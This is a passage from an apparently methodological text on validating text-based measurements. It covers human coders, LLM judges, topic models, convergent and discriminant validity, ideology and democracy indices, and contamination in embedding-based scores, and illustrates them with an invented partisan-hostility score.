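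Coders also use what they know about the speaker. Van der Velden and colleagues describe earlier work in which coders were more likely to read the same sentence as favouring immigration if it came from a left-wing party than from a populist right-wing one. The hypothetical team can test for this by swapping the party names in some posts and giving the two versions to different coders. If the ratings change, the coders are partly rating the parties. The team should also correlate the hostility score separately with the ratings of coders who support each party, because a good average correlation could hide that the score matches only one side's ratings.

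These checks detect only differences that exist among the coders or that the team thinks to test. If all the coders mistake an unfamiliar dialect for aggression, no agreement statistic will show it. Human labels can show that a score reproduces the judgement of particular people who applied a particular definition. To conclude that the score measures the construct, the team also needs reasons to trust that judgement, such as the coders' training, the variety of their backgrounds and the results of tests that don't depend on them.

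### Language models as judges

AI developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate the output of other AI systems. These models, called *judges*, rate properties such as helpfulness, safety or toxicity. The invented hostility score works in much the same way, but it rates posts written by people. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers first justified these judges mainly by correlating their ratings with human ones, so any weakness in the human ratings also weakens that justification.

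*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that in 13 studies, LLM judges agreed with human experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. But on one dataset in the review, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them. A judge that does well on ordinary material may therefore miss the errors it is supposed to catch.

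An overall agreement score can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34, for whether the reply embellished what the user had said, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help. The vote did no better overall than the best single model, which reached 0.75.

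Results vary just as much for personality-like traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model ratings of the same 300 chatbot responses correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. The researchers chose responses that covered a wide range of the judges' scores, which tends to raise correlations, so agreement on ordinary responses may be lower.

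Using several model judges doesn't remove errors that they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models and three people, two of them independent clinicians, rated whether medical AI systems had responded appropriately when important information was missing. On a sample of 50 responses, the models were more lenient than the clinicians. But one clinician approved 52% of the responses and the other 70%, with a kappa of only 0.47 between them, so how lenient a model seemed depended partly on which clinician it was compared with. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that model judges also gave inconsistent ratings when they rated the same text more than once.

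Some tests use almost no human judgement. Haman had models write 1,000 short posts about academic research in five categories, such as praise and sarcastic criticism, and kept only those that three leading models put in the same category. Haman then checked the labels. The best cheap models agreed with these labels 97–99% of the time, which shows that they can match expensive models on clear cases, for a few dollars per 50,000 posts. The test provides little evidence about borderline cases, because the selection removed them.

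Borderline cases can lead researchers to choose the wrong LLM judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explain that the usual instructions force raters to pick one answer even when two are reasonable. Suppose coders label 100 posts, of which 20 could reasonably count as hostile or not, and they call all 20 hostile. Judge A labels the 80 clear posts correctly but calls the 20 borderline ones harmless. Judge B calls the borderline posts hostile but gets 10 of the clear ones wrong. Judge B agrees with the coders on 90% of posts and Judge A on only 80%, even though all of Judge A's labels are reasonable.

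Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In this example, Judge A would then score 100%. The later version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports tests with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. The standard method sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. The two methods should mostly agree on tasks with few borderline cases.

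### Human checks of topic models

Comparing labels requires categories that exist in advance, but a *topic model*, like the one Quinn and colleagues used on Senate speeches, derives its categories from the text. It finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The researcher then names each group, for example "health care", and often treats the result as a measure of how much attention someone gives that subject.

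Researchers can easily give a topic the wrong name. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, fitted topic models to 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. The ten most probable words of one topic included "health", "care", "affordable" and "medicaid", but they named it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" after reading posts in which it was prominent. Finding that female legislators talk more about health care would mean something quite different from finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

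Ying and colleagues developed tests that crowdworkers can do quickly, building on a method Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009. In one test, a worker sees four sets of four words, three from the same topic and one, the intruder, from another. For example, three sets might contain words such as "nominee", "judge" and "jury", while the fourth is "serve, veterans, overseas, fight". If a topic is coherent, workers should spot the intruder far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. They did so nearly 85% of the time for a model with 100 topics. They did worst on a model that the researchers deliberately stopped after a single step of fitting.

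This shows that a topic's words belong together, but it doesn't test the topic's name. To test the names, workers read a post and chose the best of four topic names. The researchers had named the topics after reading 50 posts per topic, and they compared their names with ones that assistants chose from word lists alone. When all four names concerned domestic policy, workers picked the right one 78.8% of the time with the researchers' names and 71.7% with the assistants' names. When the three wrong names all concerned foreign or military affairs, workers picked the right one 96.4% of the time with the researchers' names. With those names, the model could support a claim about domestic policy as a whole much better than a claim about student debt in particular.

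Few researchers had published tests of this kind. Ying and colleagues reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. More than half gave only lists of words as evidence of what the topics meant, and only five reported a test designed for their own case. The researchers may have read many documents without reporting it, but readers can't judge checks that aren't reported.

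The crowdworkers' tests are cheap, at roughly $25 to $60 for 500 tasks, but they have no pass mark. Technical documents are harder to read than senators' posts, so a lower result may reflect the material and not the model. The tests also can't show whether the model correctly estimates how much of each document belongs to a topic. Workers may recognise a topic perfectly even when the model overestimates its share, and a study of how much attention senators give to health care depends on those estimates.

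## Testing convergent validity against other measures

Human labels are expensive, but there is often a published instrument for the same construct. A team can then test convergent validity by comparing the new measure's scores with that instrument's. The difficulty, according to Quinn and colleagues, is that people distrust a new measure if its results differ from those of the established one, but the new measure is probably unnecessary if the results are exactly the same.

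Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a new measure should differ only slightly from existing ones, and that researchers must be able to justify the differences. This is good advice when the existing measures are sound, but a good replacement for a flawed measure may have to differ a lot. For example, one program used cost as a stand-in for patients' needs, and a better measure had to rank many Black patients much higher.

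A new measure that only matches an existing one may still be useful if it costs less or covers more cases. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, report that placing 900 tweets on a left–right scale cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with people. Wider coverage matters in election research because measures based on votes in Congress can't place candidates who have never held a seat there. But researchers can check agreement only on cases that both measures cover, and the new measure may work less well on the other cases it covers.

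### Choosing a comparison measure

The comparison measure needs good evidence of its own validity, and its errors should have different causes from the new measure's errors. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between the two may otherwise give a false sense of security. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other programs that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but this agreement would not reveal the weakness they share.

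The invented team expects its hostility scores to agree with other validated measures of partisan hostility. It considers four invented candidates:

| Comparison measure | What it shares with the hostility score | How the comparison could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A count of insulting words | A tendency to respond to swearing | Both rise with profanity, so they agree even where nobody is hostile to a party |
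| A second language model with the same prompt | The definition, and probably much of the text it learned from | Both rate any angry post as hostile |
| A classifier trained on posts that users reported | User reports, which the team has already used as an outcome | Agreement mostly repeats the earlier test of predictive validity |
| A survey of how the authors feel about the other party | Very little | It measures the author instead of the post, so even a good score may agree with it only moderately |

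The survey is the most independent of the four measures but matches the team's definition least closely. A moderate correlation with the survey could be better evidence than a high correlation with the second language model. The team should use at least two measures with different weaknesses and decide beforehand how much agreement it expects with each.

Measures can also agree because they follow the same procedure. Le Mens and Gallego had language models place British party manifestos on policy scales and compared the results with placements by political scientists, who had rated the manifestos sentence by sentence. The models agreed more closely with the experts when they also rated single sentences. When a model was given a whole manifesto at once, it agreed less with the experts on how manifestos from the same party differed. Le Mens and Gallego suspect that the similar procedure explains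 the difference. Rating single sentences may also be more accurate, and their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

When two measures disagree, the cause may be the definition, the instrument or both. Wallach and colleagues point out that comparing instruments that share a definition can help identify the cause. In their example, human annotators count five patterns of demeaning language in a chatbot's outputs. If a classifier trained to find the same five patterns gives very different counts, at least one instrument is faulty. If the comparison measure uses another definition of demeaning text, or measures a related concept such as stereotyping, a large difference could come from the definitions, the instruments or both.

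Making both comparisons on the same texts can show which source matters more. Suppose the team uses its scores to label 1,000 posts as hostile or not hostile. It also labels the posts with a classifier built on the team's own definition and with an older instrument that counts attacks on politicians as hostile.

| Compared with the hostility score | Disagreements in all 1,000 posts | In the 200 posts that attack politicians | In the other 800 posts |
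|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the same definition | 60 (6%) | 12 (6%) | 48 (6%) |
| Older instrument with a different definition | 160 (16%) | 112 (56%) | 48 (6%) |

The older instrument disagrees with the score much more often than the classifier does, but only on posts that attack politicians. The two definitions differ on those posts, so the team has no reason to adjust its score to match the older instrument. If the extra disagreements had been spread evenly over all the posts, the difference in definitions would have explained them poorly.

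The remaining 6% probably reflects errors in the instruments, and the team has to read those posts to find out which instrument is wrong.

### When the group explains the agreement

A high correlation between two measures can come entirely from differences between groups. Imagine two parties of equal size, one at −1 on a left–right scale and the other at +1. Two measures place every politician at the party's position plus a personal deviation:

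x = party + u

y = party + v

The deviations u and v each have a variance of 0.09 and are unrelated to each other. The variance of the party positions is 1, so each measure has a total variance of 1.09. The two measures share only the party positions, so their covariance is 1. Across all politicians, the correlation is therefore

1 / 1.09 ≈ 0.92

The measures agree almost perfectly about who is on the left and who is on the right, but within either party the correlation between them is 0.

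A plain party label correlates with each measure at 1/√1.09, or about 0.96, so each measure correlates more strongly with the label than with the other measure.

If w is the correlation between the two measures within each party, the correlation across all politicians is

(1 + 0.09w) / 1.09

The overall correlation barely changes with w, the correlation within parties. It is 0.97 when the measures agree fairly well within parties (w = 0.67), and still 0.83 when they rank the members of each party in exactly opposite orders (w = −1). A researcher who sees only the overall correlation could easily miss the difference between a measure that identifies moderates and one that doesn't.

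This difference matters a great deal for studying whether moderates win more elections than extremists from the same party, but it doesn't matter for just guessing a politician's party.

Correlations within groups, such as political parties, are usually lower than the overall correlation even for a good measure, because members of one group differ less from each other and the same amount of error is larger relative to those differences. Researchers should therefore report the overall correlation, the correlations within groups and the result of using the group label alone as the measure.

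The invented hostility score could have the same problem across forums. If posts in one forum are far more hostile than posts in another, two instruments may agree strongly overall but disagree about which posts within a forum are hostile. A moderator who works in one forum needs the instruments to agree within that forum.

### Measures of politicians' ideology

Political scientists have found much the same pattern in real data. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates’ Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, compared six measures of the ideology of candidates for the US Congress. The measures used candidates' votes in state legislatures, questionnaire answers, Twitter followers and campaign donors, and the opinions of survey respondents and experts. The papers that introduced these measures all described them as measures of ideology.

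The measures typically put more than 95% of candidates in the right party. Within parties they agreed much less:

| Pair of measures | Correlation among Democrats | Correlation among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| State legislature votes and questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Survey respondents and experts | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Twitter followers and campaign donors | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Twitter followers and state legislature votes | 0.23 | 0.29 |
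| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The first two pairs agree comparatively well, but the measures in each pair aren't independent. The researchers who scored state legislators used the same questionnaire to put different states on one scale. Survey respondents and experts both judge candidates by reputation, so a loud candidate may seem extreme to both.

Tausanovitch and Warshaw offer two explanations for the low averages. Each measure may reflect something specific to its source, such as what makes people donate, or all six may measure ideology with a lot of error. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Two measures that each have a reliability of 0.57 within a party would correlate at only 0.57 even if they measured the same thing.

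Random error can't explain why vote-based and donor-based measures show different histories of party polarisation. Votes in the House of Representatives show the parties moving steadily apart between 1980 and 2012, with nearly all of the movement among Republicans. Donor data show them beginning to separate only in the mid-1990s, with most of the movement among Democrats. Someone looking for the causes of polarisation would therefore be explaining different events depending on the measure they used.

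Tausanovitch and Warshaw also tested how well the measures predict votes in the House. A candidate's party alone predicted about 92% of individual votes from 2001 to 2012. Adding the donor measure removed only 1% of the remaining errors, and adding the survey measure removed 8.4% in the years it covered. These small improvements partly reflect party discipline, which leaves little else to predict. Even DW-NOMINATE, the standard measure built from the House votes themselves, removed only 15%.

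The newer measures are mainly meant to place candidates who have no record in Congress. For candidates who later won a seat, the survey measure removed only 2% of the errors in predicting their votes, so its results for sitting members were a poor guide to its results for newcomers. The measure based on state legislature votes removed the most errors, 9.4%, but it exists only for candidates who have served in a state legislature.

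Votes in Congress are not a perfect measure of ideology either. Party leaders influence how members vote and which bills come up, so a measure could capture a candidate's beliefs well and still predict votes badly. Tausanovitch and Warshaw therefore advise against treating any of these measures as ideology itself. Someone who studies donors can still use the donor measure, provided the conclusions are about donors.

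### Placing political texts with language models

Le Mens and Gallego asked language models to place tweets by members of Congress on a scale from 0, extremely left, to 100, extremely right. About 20 people also rated each tweet without being told who wrote it. The researchers collected these human ratings in November 2023, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so that model could not have memorised them. The table shows how the results compare with the average human rating. BERT is an older language model, which the researchers trained on about a million tweets to recognise the author's party.

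| Method | Correlation for all tweets | Democrats' tweets | Republicans' tweets | Tweets scored, out of 899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 557 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 626 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 840 |
| BERT classifier | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 899 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and the BERT classifier look almost equally good overall, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was much worse at ordering Democrats' tweets and better at ordering Republicans'. Researchers who used it to compare the two parties' internal divisions could mistake this difference in accuracy for a political difference.

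GPT-4o's correlations are lower within parties than overall, but still far from zero. The human benchmark is modest, since two randomly chosen raters correlated at 0.55 across the tweets GPT-4o had scored, but at only 0.20 for Democrats' tweets and 0.22 for Republicans'. GPT-4o's correlation with a single rater was 0.70 overall and 0.34 within each party, so it predicted one person's rating better than another person's rating did.

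The correlations in the table also cover different sets of tweets, because the models could leave a tweet unscored as non-political. GPT-4o left more than a third unscored. Human raters were also more likely to call these tweets non-political, so the omissions seem reasonable, but leaving out ambiguous tweets probably made GPT-4o's task easier. A fairer comparison would use only tweets that every method scored.

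Neither the raters nor the models received a definition of "left" or "right". Their agreement shows that the models can reproduce the ordinary American understanding of these words, which may differ from a political scientist's definition.

In a second test, Le Mens and Gallego averaged the scores of 100 tweets from each of 98 senators. The best models' averages correlated strongly with the senators' voting records, both overall and within each party. This is better evidence than agreement with raters, because a voting record doesn't depend on how anyone reads a tweet. However, a model may recognise a well-known senator's tweets and draw on what it has learned about that senator. Researchers could check this by removing names and other clues and scoring the tweets again.

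These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Le Mens and Gallego warn other researchers not to treat their results as a reason to skip validation, since a model that places American tweets accurately on one scale may fail on another scale or in another country.

### Twitter measures of well-being

A comparison with an independent measure can expose a fault that similar instruments share. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of estimating the well-being of US counties from more than a billion tweets. It checked the estimates against a Gallup telephone survey with 1.73 million responses from 1,208 counties.

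Two popular word-based methods gave results in the wrong direction, with higher-scoring counties reporting lower life satisfaction. The correlation was −0.21 for the list of positive-emotion words in LIWC and −0.27 for LabMT, a set of about 10,000 common words that people had rated from sad to happy.

The researchers traced much of the problem to a few very common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. "Lol" can signal irony, flirting or sympathy as well as amusement.

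An invented example shows how so few words can reverse a ranking. The figures are uses per 10,000 words.

| County | "Lol", "love" and "good" | Other positive words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 25 | 110 | 135 |

County A gets the higher total because people there write "lol", "love" and "good" twice as often, even though people in County B use more of the other positive words.

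When Jaidka and colleagues removed these three words from LIWC, its correlation with reported happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT raised its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Both correlations were still small, and because the researchers chose the words after examining how individual words related to the survey, the changes would need testing on new data.

LIWC and LabMT were wrong in the same direction, partly because of the same words. If the researchers had compared the two only with each other, any agreement would have wrongly suggested that both were accurate.

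Unrepresentative samples and differences between states don't fully explain the result. It persisted when the researchers adjusted both samples to match the population's age, sex, income and education, and when they compared only counties within the same state. However, controlling for a county's income and education weakened most of the associations, which suggests that the words partly reflect class differences in how people write.

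The level of comparison also mattered. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same questions, the LIWC list correlated with well-being at about 0.04, close to zero but not negative. A method can give different results for people and for places, so researchers need to test it at the level where they plan to use it.

Methods that learned from whole sentences or from people's survey answers did better than the word lists, and their correlations with the Gallup survey had the expected signs. The highest correlations, between 0.51 and 0.64, came from models trained on the Gallup results themselves. Such a model can help estimate well-being where survey data are thin, but, as with the model fitted to heart disease deaths, its agreement with Gallup is weaker evidence about what it measures.

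Some of what these models learn may have more to do with wealth than well-being. They can treat words such as "taxes" and "mortgages" as signs of well-being because wealthier people use them more. But some of the models predicted part of the differences in happiness that income and education couldn't explain, so they were not measuring wealth alone.

### Democracy indices

Measures of democracy agree closely. *Relationships between democracy measures* gives a median correlation of 0.87 between pairs of graded indices. But close agreement does not guarantee that two indices will support the same conclusions. In *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, Casper and Tufis (2003) used data from more than 120 countries between 1951 and 1992 to test one statistical model of what makes countries democratic. They repeated the test with different indices, periods and levels of economic development.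 Some findings held in every version of the test, but most did not.

*Example Analysis*, a tutorial for users of a combined democracy index, reproduces part of this work for the years 1975 to 1992. It uses three indices: Polity, Vanhanen's index and the ratings of the organisation Freedom House. Of the model's nine predictors, seven gave the same answer about statistical significance with all three. Average income, for example, was significant with every index and inflation with none. The other two depended on the index. Here are their estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets:

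| Predictor | Polity | Vanhanen | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to trade | −0.009 (0.004) | −0.012 (0.008) | −0.004 (0.002) |
| Presidential system | 0.508 (0.416) | 0.011 (0.621) | 0.607 (0.191) |

Trade was statistically significant only with Polity, and presidential systems only with Freedom House. A researcher who had used a single index might have reported a finding that the other two would not support. But the estimates for trade were negative with all three indices, and those for presidential systems were all positive, so much of the apparent conflict may come from imprecise estimates. To show that two indices really disagree, researchers have to put them on the same scale and test the difference between their estimates.

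Agreement among the indices can also make researchers too confident in a result. Economic growth was significant with all three. The tutorial then repeated the analysis with the combined index, drawing 1,000 sets of plausible democracy scores to represent the uncertainty in each country's rating. With this uncertainty included, growth was no longer significant.

*Comparing measures of democracy* (Vaccaro, 2021) examined the three indices above and the V-Dem project's Polyarchy index for 1972 to 2018. Correlations between the indices ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but Vaccaro found that they were not interchangeable in studies of what makes countries democratic.

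Indices of democracy can disagree partly because they define democracy differently. Vanhanen's index uses only competition between parties and turnout at elections. Freedom House also counts civil liberties and the rule of law. A government that silences newspapers while holding competitive elections may therefore lose points on Freedom House's index but not on Vanhanen's.

Scores also cluster at different ends of the scales. In Vanhanen's index, 26% of yearly country scores were at the minimum and could not fall further, while in Polity, 19% were at the maximum and could not rise. In three of the four indices, most countries score near one end or the other, which helps keep the overall correlations high. As with the two parties, agreement about which countries are clearly democratic is little evidence that the indices agree on differences among democracies.

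Agreement between measures can also weaken over time. The correlation between Vanhanen's index and V-Dem's fell from 0.92 in 1975 to 0.77 in 2015, so a comparison from decades ago may no longer hold. Vaccaro advises choosing an index for theoretical reasons where possible, and otherwise checking the findings with several indices.

### The dispute over democratic backsliding

The choice of measure also affects whether democracy seems to be declining worldwide. Several indices that rely on expert judgement show a recent decline. But in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng used records that need less judgement, such as whether governments lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

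Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become stricter or more pessimistic as talk of democratic decline spread, or leaders may be undermining democracy in subtler ways that such records miss. They don't rule out the second explanation, but they argue that the existing evidence does not establish a global decline.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of them from V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the records cover too little of what democracy means. A government can put pressure on judges and journalists while still holding elections, and it may still lose them. They add that supposedly objective records also require judgement about what to count and how. They found little sign that V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic over time.

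Little and Meng compared several expert-based indices with a measure that depends much less on expert opinion, so the comparison could reveal a bias the indices share. But their measure also covers less than the indices do. The gap between them could therefore come from the experts' judgement or from the difference in definition, and comparing the overall trends can't separate the two.

Researchers could compare experts' answers about a specific matter, such as whether leaders obey term limits, with records of the same matter. They could also ask experts to rate the same descriptions of imaginary countries every few years. If those ratings fell, the experts' standards would have shifted. If the ratings stayed the same, a change in standards would be a less likely explanation for the decline in ratings of real countries.

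## Testing whether the measure picks up something else

The invented hostility score correlates at 0.60 with the coders' ratings, but hostile posts are usually negative in tone, so a score that measured only general negativity would also correlate with their ratings to some extent. The team therefore has to show that its score is more closely related to hostility than to anything else it might be measuring.

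This is a test of *discriminant validity*, or how distinct the scores are from measurements of other constructs. Hostility is related to negativity, so a good hostility score should correlate with negativity, but no more strongly than hostility itself does.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives the classic example of a test that failed because it picked up something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test included subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising people's mental states. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared them with subtests of general mental alertness, such as vocabulary. The three social subtests correlated with each other at between 0.23 and 0.31, but with the mental alertness subtests at between 0.29 and 0.48, so there was no sign that social intelligence was a separate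 ability.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about courtesy reflects both people's courtesy and their habits in answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with every statement. To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

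The matrix below uses part of a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, in which schoolchildren rated their peers and took a word-association test. Reliabilities are in brackets, and the correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
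| Courtesy, word test | **0.13** | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Campbell and Fiske call for four comparisons:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should clearly correlate. Here the correlations are only 0.13 and 0.12.
- These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods. Both are below 0.14, the correlation between honesty as rated by peers and courtesy on the word test.
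- They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Those are much higher, at 0.74 and 0.27.
- The traits should be related in a similar pattern whichever methods are used. This takes at least three traits to check.

Children probably rated the peers they liked as both courteous and honest, which would explain the correlation of 0.74. If courteous children really were more honest, and both methods worked, children whose peers called them courteous should also have scored as honest on the word test, but that correlation is only 0.06.

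The word test was very unreliable, which lowers all its correlations. Correcting for this raises the two same-trait correlations to 0.27 and 0.22, still far below the corrected same-method correlations of 0.91 and 0.83. In closer cases, the correction can change the conclusion. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations without random error, and testing each comparison statistically. More elaborate models split scores into trait and method parts, but they often fail to produce usable estimates.

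Two measures can also correlate because they use the same software. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scored language models on six supposedly distinct dimensions of reasoning. Two of the metrics correlated at 0.928, which the paper attributes to a shared step that extracts the final answer from a model's output. One of these metrics tracks how consistently a model gives the same answer over three runs. Part of the correlation may be real, since a model that is nearly always right must also be consistent. Scoring the same outputs with two different extraction programs would help show how much of the correlation comes from the shared step.

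A matrix can only show whether a trait is distinct from the other traits included in it. Campbell and Fiske note that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but that researchers should also compare it with leadership. Similarly, a low correlation between the hostility score and posts' enthusiasm for gardening would not be evidence that the score measures hostility in particular. Comparing the score with a measure of general negativity would be a much harder test.

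### Negativity in the invented example

The invented team has the same language model rate each post's general negativity with a different prompt. The negativity score has a reliability of 0.90. The team corrects the correlations for random error as before.

| Invented measures compared | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility score and coders' hostility ratings | 0.60 | 0.80 |
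| Hostility score and negativity score | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Coders' hostility ratings and negativity score | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The coders' ratings suggest that hostility itself correlates with negativity at about 0.63. The hostility score correlates with negativity more strongly, at 0.77.

The gap is larger than these two figures suggest, because the score agrees imperfectly with the coders. If the score were related to negativity only through the hostility that the coders see, the two would correlate at about 0.80 × 0.63 ≈ 0.50. The actual figure of 0.77 means that negativity also affects the score in some other way. Among posts that the coders consider equally hostile, a post that is one standard deviation more negative will score higher by about

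(0.77 − 0.80 × 0.63) / (1 − 0.63²) ≈ 0.4

standard deviations. A bleak post about losing a job would therefore tend to get too high a score. If a factory closed and a whole town's posts became gloomier, the team could mistake the change for a rise in partisan hostility.

But the score measures more than negativity. With negativity held constant, its corrected correlation with the coders' ratings is still about 0.64. It could be good enough for comparing groups whose posts are equally negative.

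The team should consider other explanations, including chance, before it attributes the result to negativity. With 200 labelled posts, the 95% interval for the difference between the observed correlations of 0.65 and 0.50 runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, but with 50 posts it would include zero. The coders could also have made errors, for example by overlooking contempt in gloomy posts.

Another possible explanation is a shared method, because the same language model produced both scores. The model may tend to give extreme ratings to posts with capital letters, regardless of the prompt. To test this, the team can have the coders rate negativity as well, which completes the matrix. If the hostility score also correlates at about 0.77 with the coders' negativity ratings after correction, the model is probably responding to negativity itself. If the correlation falls to about 0.50, the model's rating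 tendencies are the more likely cause.

### Why text alone does not identify a construct

Li and colleagues argue that measures based on *unsupervised* embeddings are especially prone to this kind of mixing. An algorithm learns these embeddings from texts that have no labels for what they express.

Suppose that each post results from two properties of its author's message, hostility c and negativity z. The algorithm sees only the finished posts and tries to work back to the properties. Suppose also that c and z are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new properties:

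u = (c + z) / √2

v = (c − z) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Anyone who knows u and v can calculate c and z exactly, so a process that starts from u and v can produce the same posts with the same probabilities as one that starts from c and z. The algorithm therefore can't determine which pair it should recover, however many posts it has. If it recovers u, the resulting measure correlates at 0.71 with both hostility and negativity.

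The new pair is a rotation of the old one, and rotation leaves the joint distribution of c and z unchanged. The argument works for any angle of rotation and any number of nuisance factors.

The proof depends on the cloud being round. If c and z were spread evenly between two limits, their joint distribution would be a square, and a rotation would turn it into a diamond, which an algorithm might detect. Even then, the algorithm could not determine which side of the square corresponded to hostility. The proof also assumes that c and z are independent, which real properties of text seldom are. Under these assumptions, it shows that unlabelled text doesn't guarantee a clean measure. It doesn't show how contaminated any particular embedding is, and an embedding could happen to separate hostility well.

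Researchers often add a second problem by comparing whole embeddings. Even if an embedding kept hostility and topic in separate parts, the squared distance between two posts would be the sum of their squared differences in each part. If the posts differ by 1 in hostility and by 5 in topic, the squared distance is 1 + 25 = 26, and about 96% of it comes from topic. Using only the hostility part would avoid this, but researchers would still have to show that distance is the right way to turn that part into a score.

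Li and colleagues think that larger models alone won't solve the problem, because an embedding that preserves more information about a text also preserves more about its topic and style. This is plausible for distances between whole embeddings. It applies less clearly to a language model prompted to rate hostility, since the prompt specifies which property to rate. The proof doesn't cover prompted models or classifiers trained on labels, though either can still be contaminated, as the invented score is.

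### Counterfactual neutralisation

Li and colleagues propose a way to reduce contamination, which they call *counterfactual neutralisation*. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct while keeping everything else, such as the topic. The measure is then the difference between the two scores:

adjusted score = score of the original − score of the neutral version

Here are two invented posts about immigration:

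| Post | Original | Neutral version | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the other party's voters vermin for supporting a border policy | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| Calmly explains the same policy | 42 | 40 | 2 |

The calm post's original score of 42 came almost entirely from its topic, and subtraction removes it.

The result depends on how the model rewrites the text. If it also removes swear words and gloomy remarks, the neutral version will score lower for reasons unrelated to hostility, and the adjusted score will still include profanity and negativity. If it leaves subtle contempt in place, the adjusted score will be too low. Coders should compare a sample of originals and rewrites, without seeing the scores, to check that only the hostility has changed.

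Subtraction can also make a score less reliable, because each of the two scores has its own random error. It also assumes that topic adds the same amount to a score whether or not the post is hostile, which can't be true for posts already near the top of a 100-point scale. Li and colleagues did not try the method in their worked example, so its practical value is still unknown.

### The gratitude test

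In that worked example, the gratitude score for Reddit comments was fairly stable. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.85 across eight versions of the score with different embedding models and text processing.

Li and colleagues then tested how well they could predict the score from features they considered nuisances. Length and style features, such as the number of exclamation marks, explained only 2% of its variance. Features meant to capture topic explained 78%, and adding length and style to them explained almost no more. They concluded that the score could largely be predicted from nuisance features.

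They also tested whether adding the score to those features improved predictions of which comments people had labelled as grateful. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grateful comment ranks above a randomly chosen other comment. The features alone reached 0.966. Adding the score raised this to 0.983, which halved the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.4% to 1.7%.

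The 78% figure could reflect gratitude itself rather than serious contamination. The topic features were a compressed record of the words in each comment, and the comments with the highest gratitude scores included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". The software may treat "thanks" as a topic word, but it is also one of the best signs of gratitude. The features' own AUC of 0.966 shows that they contained most of what people use to recognise gratitude, so any accurate gratitude score would be partly predictable from them.

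The 78% doesn't show that the score is valid either. A score that only detected the word "thanks" would also be highly predictable from these features, and it would be wrong about sarcastic thanks.

The example also illustrates the proof about unsupervised embeddings poorly. Its score was the probability of a gratitude label, estimated by a model trained on labelled comments, and labels are the kind of extra information that the proof leaves out. The labels also make the gain in AUC less impressive, because the model was trained to predict the same kind of label that the test used.

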